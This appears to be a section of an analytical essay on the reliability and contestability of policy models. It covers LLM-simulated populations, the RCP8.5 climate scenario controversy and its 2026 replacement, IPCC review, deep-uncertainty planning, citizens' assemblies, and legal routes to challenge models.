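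Li and colleagues' tax study shows that an official who chooses the model with the lowest prediction error may pick one that estimates a policy's effect implausibly. Across 1,060 households, their best model predicted annual spending with an average error 2.1 per cent lower than assuming that each household would spend the same as before. The tax cut gave households an average of about 221 yuan by the end of the year, and in the simulation it made them spend 904 yuan less. People might save a tax cut, but it is hard to believe that they would cut their spending by four times its value.

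The language of the prompts also affected the results. In a separate test, Li and colleagues raised both the price of a planned purchase and the household's credit limit by 50%. Average spending rose by about 17,100 yuan with English prompts and about 1,200 yuan with Chinese prompts.

Park and colleagues found that, across their five experiments, simulations based on interviews and surveys ranked the experiments well, with a correlation of 0.92, but overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. A correlation can be high even if every estimated effect is five times too large, so a ministry using such a tool to decide whether a leaflet was worth the money would greatly overestimate the leaflet's effect.

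Koaik and colleagues also simulated how people would have behaved under different pandemic rules. In the simulation, 93 per cent of people stayed at home under the actual restrictions in April 2020, and 73 per cent did under looser ones. It is plausible that fewer people would stay at home under looser rules, but the 73 per cent figure can't be checked because nobody observed that scenario. They accept that the result shows plausible behaviour and does not establish cause and effect.

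### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, start from this gap. Accuracy scores can't validate forecasts for policies that nobody adopts. They also warn that a good simulation can do harm. One that helps officials to design services for immigrants could help other officials to find the most effective way to drive them out. They propose three preconditions:

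- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Developers should check them against what members of those groups report, as well as against historical data that discrimination may have shaped, and state what the model can't capture. If developers can't do this, officials should limit the simulation to groups for which they can.
- The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure. They should also see the results in plain language and be able to challenge them before officials use them.
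- The public record should name who commissioned, designed and checked the simulation. Whoever commissioned it should not control the checking, and people harmed by its use need a formal way to object.

Independent checking does the most to fix the weaknesses in these studies, because an outsider has less reason to choose a flattering comparison. Involving residents also helps, because they may notice omissions such as night-shift workers, but they can't know how a whole city would respond to a policy it has never had. Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any difference between a simulation and a community's own reports as a failure of the model, since people also misjudge their own future behaviour.

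### Forecasts that can be scored

Short-range forecasts allow much stronger tests. Before the US presidential election of November 2024, the polling startup Aaru gave its simulated voters news and asked how they would vote. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) reports that Aaru favoured Kamala Harris in four of the seven battleground states. Donald Trump won all seven. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink responded that the forecast had been close to a coin flip (*AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, Semafor, 2024).

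Fink had a point, because a 53 per cent forecast will often be wrong. The Brier score handles this by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Aaru's seven state forecasts average about 0.23, which is slightly better than always saying 50 per cent. Even this small advantage is weak evidence, because the states tend to swing together.

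Simulated voters have since had a larger test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 races, simulated voters missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can check the margins.

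AI systems do much better when they forecast events directly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects probabilities from people and AI systems and scores them once the results are known. On its questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

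Those scores don't carry over to policy models, because a model can forecast what will happen accurately without being able to predict what would have happened under another policy. A city could still use the method for its road charge. The builders of a simulation would publish a forecast of what traffic will be three months after the charge begins, alongside a simple statistical forecast. If the city introduced the charge in randomly chosen districts first, it could measure the charge's effect by comparing them with the others. After testing several policies this way, officials would know how much to trust the simulation over a few months, but they would have little evidence about its accuracy over decades.

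## Who can challenge a model, and with what effect

A failed test corrects a model only if somebody can bring the result to the people who run or use it, and those people have to respond. An effective challenge needs four things:

- access to the model, or at least to its inputs and results
- the skill to find a fault
- a place to be heard, such as a journal, a court or a public consultation
- a duty on the model's owners or users to answer, by changing something or by giving reasons for refusing

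Governments that negotiated with RAINS had all four. Keepin and Wynne lacked the last, because IIASA could dispute their findings without changing its scenarios. Critics of RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs, were in much the same position for years.

### A future built on coal

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) presents a pathway produced with IIASA's MESSAGE model. The pathway assumes a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. Emissions rise throughout the century, and in 2013 the IPCC estimated that this would warm the world by about 4.3 °C by 2081–2100. The paper's full title calls the emissions "comparatively high". They were at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by then, which doesn't mean that the pathway had a 10 per cent chance of happening.

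Coal use in RCP8.5 grows about fivefold by 2100, which seemed less strange in 2011 than it does now. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that global coal use had risen by nearly 50 per cent over the previous decade. At that pace it would have grown fivefold in about 40 years.

The weak point was the assumed supply of coal. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, found that energy projections commonly had coal replacing oil and gas after 2050. Modellers had treated the supply as almost unlimited because they relied on old figures suggesting that reserves would last 300 years or more. But those figures counted all the coal that geologists had identified, including coal that may never be recoverable, according to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017). In a 2017 journal article, Ritchie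 and Dowlatabadi called futures with so much coal "exceptionally unlikely" and advised against prioritising RCP8.5's successor in research.

### How the worst case became "business as usual"

Detlef van Vuuren, who helped develop the RCPs, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome. Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual". In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

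The design of the set made the mistake easy. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers comparing worlds with and without policy had no milder RCP to use as the world without it. Climate modellers also had a technical reason to favour RCP8.5, because strong heating stands out from natural variation in the weather and they need fewer runs to see its effects.

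### What the critics got in reply

Pielke complains on the website of AEI, an American think tank, that climate scientists largely ignored the 2017 coal article. A comment in *Nature* was harder to ignore. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) told researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

The response was mixed. Writing in 2020 on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Gavin Schmidt of NASA was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't consider the change very substantive. Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario itself, RCP8.5. According to a summary by TABLE, they showed that total emissions since 2005 were closer to RCP8.5 than to any other RCP, and argued that it would remain a good match until 2050. This is weak support for using it to describe 2100, because much of the disputed coal use comes after 2050. Annual emissions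 had also stopped rising as fast as the scenario assumed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) went much further, calling the continued misuse one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. On Google Scholar, they counted more than 8,500 papers from January 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, or about 16 a day. They also argued that the coal assumption affected milder scenarios. Even the no-policy version of the SSP storyline about sustainable growth keeps coal use above its current level until after 2080.

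They compared the problem to hundreds of breast cancer studies that had unknowingly used skin cancer cells. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, NASA scientists called this comparison absurd and said that counting papers doesn't show whether their results depend on the scenario being realistic. They have a point, because a study of the wrong cells gives no reliable result about breast cancer, but a study of how forests respond to 3 °C of warming can be sound even if the modeled warming came from burning an impossible amount of coal. However, a paper that reports the damage expected in 2080 "without climate policy" does depend on the scenario being realistic.

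In the same set of letters, two other scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, defended even the label, arguing that RCP8.5 did describe a world without climate policy. This misses the objection, since many different worlds without climate policy were possible and RCP8.5 was among the most extreme. They also argued that warnings about high emissions had helped bring about the policies that made the scenario unlikely. That may be true, but a warning can also prompt policy when people describe it as a worst case.

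### Why some researchers want to keep very high scenarios

The best case for high scenarios comes from calculating how likely they are. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined 10,000 emission scenarios, based on experts' estimates of future growth, with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. Emissions in 2100 exceeded those of SSP5-8.5 in only 0.03 per cent of scenarios. But heating exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre in about 0.5 per cent of runs by 2100, 7 per cent by 2150 and 20 per cent by 2300.

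The chance of extreme heating is higher than the chance of extreme emissions because a warmer planet may absorb less carbon dioxide and release more methane. A scenario with implausible emissions can therefore still represent a possible climate. Researchers who estimate damage functions also need results at high temperatures, or they have to guess how the curve continues. These are good reasons to keep running such scenarios, though the probabilities of extreme heating and emissions rest on experts' judgement about the distant future.

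Gavin Schmidt (2026) adds in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that Greenland's ice sheet melted more slowly in models than in reality, even under RCP8.5, so too much heating might bring the models closer to reality. This may be useful for now, but it relies on one error offsetting another, and repairing the ice models would be better.

### The 2026 replacement

Planning for new scenarios began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. The designers sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people later that year and opened another to scientists and other users in May 2024. The paper then went through public review at a journal, which published it in April 2026. These steps gave critics a regular way to comment. The designers also cite the critiques by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi and by Hausfather and Peters, and now call emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible.

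Van Vuuren, Ziehn and colleagues name cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends as the reasons. They acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgement and give no probabilities. All their scenarios also assume that climate change does not harm the economy, an assumption that is least believable in the hottest scenarios.

The new high scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies. The table compares it with its predecessor, using figures from Hausfather.

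| | SSP5-8.5 | New high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100, billion tonnes | 126 | 55 |
| Total emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | About 7,600 | 3,820 |
| Central estimate of warming in 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C |

The scenarios no longer include a baseline without climate policy. A medium scenario instead keeps the policies of 2025 in place and reaches 2.9 °C of warming in 2100. All of the lowest scenarios now exceed 1.5 °C for a time.

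Only part of the fall at the top of the scenario range is real progress. Hausfather and colleagues take the average of the old no-policy scenarios, about 3.5 °C, as their best guess of where the world was heading. They calculate that current policies lead to about 2.8 °C, so policy and technology have removed roughly 0.7 °C. The other 1 °C of the gap between RCP8.5 and the present course isn't progress, because RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome. Nobody can check the 3.5 °C, but it is a much fairer starting point for measuring progress than RCP8.5.

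### Trump's "good riddance"

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and said that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues list the post's errors. The IPCC doesn't make or own the scenarios, and it had admitted nothing. A group convened by the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project had designed the new scenarios in an update planned years earlier. A scenario isn't a forecast, and the world was still heading for 2.5 to 3 °C of warming.

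The White House had been more careful a year before, when it criticised federal agencies in an executive order of May 2025 for using RCP8.5 and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. That warning was real, and opponents of climate policy could quote it because researchers had gone so long without fixing the problem. After Trump's post, Associated Press (2026) reported that people who play down climate change were using the update to attack decades of the IPCC's work.

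### Would earlier correction have cost less?

The scenario's developers could have corrected the label in 2011 by adding a mid-range no-policy pathway to the set, which would have required only one more series of runs from climate modellers. Written warnings alone would probably not have been enough, because the RCP database already carried a warning against reading the differences between pathways as the effect of climate policy, and many users read them that way anyway.

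Changing the high scenario itself was harder, because climate modellers update their scenarios in rounds. Modellers began producing the data for SSP5-8.5 around 2015, and climate groups finished their runs in 2020. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's journal article appeared in the middle of that round, so even a critic whom everyone believed would have had to either persuade dozens of teams to start again or wait for the next round. Schmidt thinks a decade between updates is far too long and that yearly updates are possible if funders pay for them. The NASA scientists had already noted that most of the modellers who prepare the scenarios do so as unpaid volunteers.

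By 2026 the delay had left readers with thousands of papers to sort into sound and misleading ones. Schmidt says that banks and consultants treated such scenarios as predictions, and that people planning for climate impacts often assumed one pathway was the most likely. How much money this wasted is unclear. For the US government's social cost of carbon, the working group of 2010 took its scenarios from a Stanford Energy Modeling Forum study, and the 2023 value used the same probabilistic projections as Sarofim and colleagues. Pielke and Ritchie's claim that the government based the social cost of carbon on IPCC scenarios is therefore too simple.

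Earlier correction would therefore have been easier, especially for the label. It might not have changed the politics much, since opponents of climate policy could have found another target, but their argument would have been weaker.

### Government approval and expert maps

The IPCC has a stronger duty to answer criticism than most scientific bodies. Experts can comment on its drafts, and the authors must respond to each comment. They received more than 59,000 comments on the 2022 report on cutting emissions. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, while the authors check that it still matches the chapters.

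This approval procedure changes what the summary says about the models, but it comes too late to change the runs. At the 2014 approval meeting in Berlin, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. The 2022 summary states that most pathways make no explicit assumptions about global equity, but the pathways themselves stayed the same. Critics from the Global South were making a similar point about equity. Governments also sometimes want to remove a finding because it is awkward rather than wrong.

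Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's work on that 2014 report, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a different role for experts in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They argue that nobody can first settle the goal and then leave the means to technicians, because a government that learns its temperature target would require enormous plantations of energy crops may reasonably want to reconsider the target. In their view, experts should act as mapmakers who set out several paths, each with its costs, side effects and underlying values. Politicians and the public would choose among them, and after seeing the results, everyone could revise the path and the goal.

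The 2014 summary reports how much more it would cost to meet a target of about 2 °C if certain technologies were unavailable or limited. The median increase was 7 per cent with a phase-out of nuclear power, 64 per cent with limited bioenergy and 138 per cent without carbon capture and storage. Someone who opposes nuclear power can see that phasing it out added little to the cost in these models. The 138 per cent figure is less reliable because it comes from only four models, and many others could not meet the target without carbon capture and storage.

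The paths an assessment can map still depend on who does the modelling. Edenhofer's own institute, PIK, runs one of the main IAMs, and the 2014 report could not show paths that no modelling team had explored, such as those without economic growth. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessors to consult widely about which paths to include. That would help, but somebody would still have to pay for the missing model runs.

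### Planning without agreed probabilities

Much of the dispute over RCP8.5 was about which future is most likely. Decision making under deep uncertainty is a set of methods for people who can't agree on that. Analysts test a proposed plan against many futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then search for a plan that does tolerably well in all of those futures.

One common measure is regret, the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost in the same future. Suppose a city can build a low sea wall for $1 billion, a high one for $3 billion, or, for $1.3 billion, a low one with foundations wide enough that the city can raise it later for another $1.5 billion. If the sea rises a lot, the ordinary low wall fails and floods cost $6 billion.

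| Plan | Cost if the sea rises a little | Cost if it rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $1 billion | $7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| High wall | $3 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Low wall, wide foundations | $1.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion |

The third plan has the smallest possible regret, and the city never had to decide how likely a large rise was. A scenario like RCP8.5 is useful here for testing whether a plan fails. Somebody must still choose which futures to include. Including an absurdly high rise could make the city spend too much, and leaving out a serious one could make a fragile plan look safe.

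London's flood planners work in a similar way. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, lists different sequences of works for different amounts of sea-level rise, along with what the agency should monitor. When the agency updated the plan in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences in inner London by 15 years, to 2050. A regular review therefore changed a construction deadline without anyone first having to win an argument about which scenario was right. This is easier for the agency because it can measure sea level, while few indicators would show a finance ministry as clearly that its carbon price was wrong.

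### Asking the public

Members of the public can also challenge the choices in an IAM. Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees commissioned, brought together 108 people chosen to resemble the population. After hearing from experts in 2020, 99 per cent of its members supported using forests to remove carbon dioxide. Only 42 per cent supported burning energy crops and storing the carbon, the method that many IAM pathways depend on. The same share supported filtering carbon dioxide from the air.

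The government's 2021 strategy still set a target for engineered removal. Ministers did not have to follow the assembly's views or explain each departure from them, so it is hard to tell how the assembly affected this decision.

After protests against France's fuel tax, President Macron asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut emissions fairly, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They produced 149 proposals, including many rules, bans and subsidies, but no new carbon tax. Models that represent all climate policy as a carbon price would have missed this preference for other measures. Parliament adopted some proposals in a 2021 law, often in weaker form, and members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Macron's promise did at least give them a standard to hold him to.

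### Do legal rights reach policy models?

The best-known legal rights against AI protect individuals. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that computers make alone and that seriously affect a person. In one case, a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

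The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. But this right covers only decisions about individuals in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions and requires a way for individuals to contest decisions about them.

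Suppose a city uses a simulated population to choose which bus routes to close. A resident who loses the only bus to the hospital is seriously affected, but these rights would probably not apply, because no system made a decision about that resident or used their data.

Older rules about fair public decisions offer more scope to challenge a model. In 2008 the drug company Eisai challenged NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. NICE had restricted an Alzheimer's drug partly because of an economic model, and had given Eisai a version that it could read but not rerun with other assumptions. The Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to provide a fully working copy so that Eisai could make its case properly. The court did not decide whether the model was right. NICE kept the restriction after Eisai tested the model, but lifted it in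 2011 after a new review.

In 2017 the Dutch Council of State took a similar view of AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on nature reserves. The Council said the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations without being asked, and in time for people to contest them.

Both rulings concerned models that informed a public decision, so they are a better precedent for AI-built policy models than the right to an explanation of a credit score. But most bus passengers can't pay for lawyers and modellers, as Eisai could, and there must be a formal decision to challenge. If a minister drops an idea because a simulation predicted that the public would dislike it, nobody outside government may learn that the simulation existed.

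### Private owners, quick updates and cheap checks

A court can only order a public body to hand over what it has, and a city that has bought a simulated survey may have little more than a table of percentages. The city could fix this before the purchase by negotiating a contract that lets it, and anyone with a formal right to object, change the inputs and rerun the simulation for a limited period.

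Climate researchers kept using the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 for too long, but AI models can create the opposite problem because a vendor may replace the underlying language model several times a year. If a challenge takes a year and the vendor updates its model every four months, a successful critic will have shown a fault in a version that is three updates old. The vendor can then say that it has fixed the fault, and the critic must start again. A public body could prevent this by keeping the version behind a decision available until the period for objections ends, and by rerunning each successful challenge on every later version.

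AI could help most with skill. Hsiang's team found the error in Uzbekistan's data by removing one country at a time from the damage study. A simple loop in a program can do this, and a coding agent could run such checks on every study that a central bank plans to use. AI can also make rival models easier to build and run. Schmidt expects that machine-learning emulators, fast programs trained to imitate a full climate model, may soon let researchers run far more scenarios than they can now. A residents' group could ask an AI system to rebuild the city's bus model with the group's own assumptions and see whether the same routes would close.

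Early evidence on AI checkers was discouraging. In a 2025 study led by the economist Abel Brodeur, 288 researchers worked in teams to reproduce published social science results. Teams without AI reproduced results as well as teams that used it as an assistant, and found more major errors. Teams that mostly let AI do the work did much worse. But the study used tools from 2024, and current systems are far better at this kind of task. The more lasting concern is that a checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, especially if both use similar language models.

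When a model is easy to check, people can also file complaints with little effort. The IPCC could answer 59,000 comments because people had to write them. If AI systems sent a million, officials required to answer each one would either fail or let another AI system write the replies. A city could instead require every technical challenge to include a model run that anyone can repeat, showing which assumption the challenger changed and how the result changed. It could then answer identical challenges together and start with those that would reverse the decision. Residents who object to the goal rather than the calculation should not need to submit a run.
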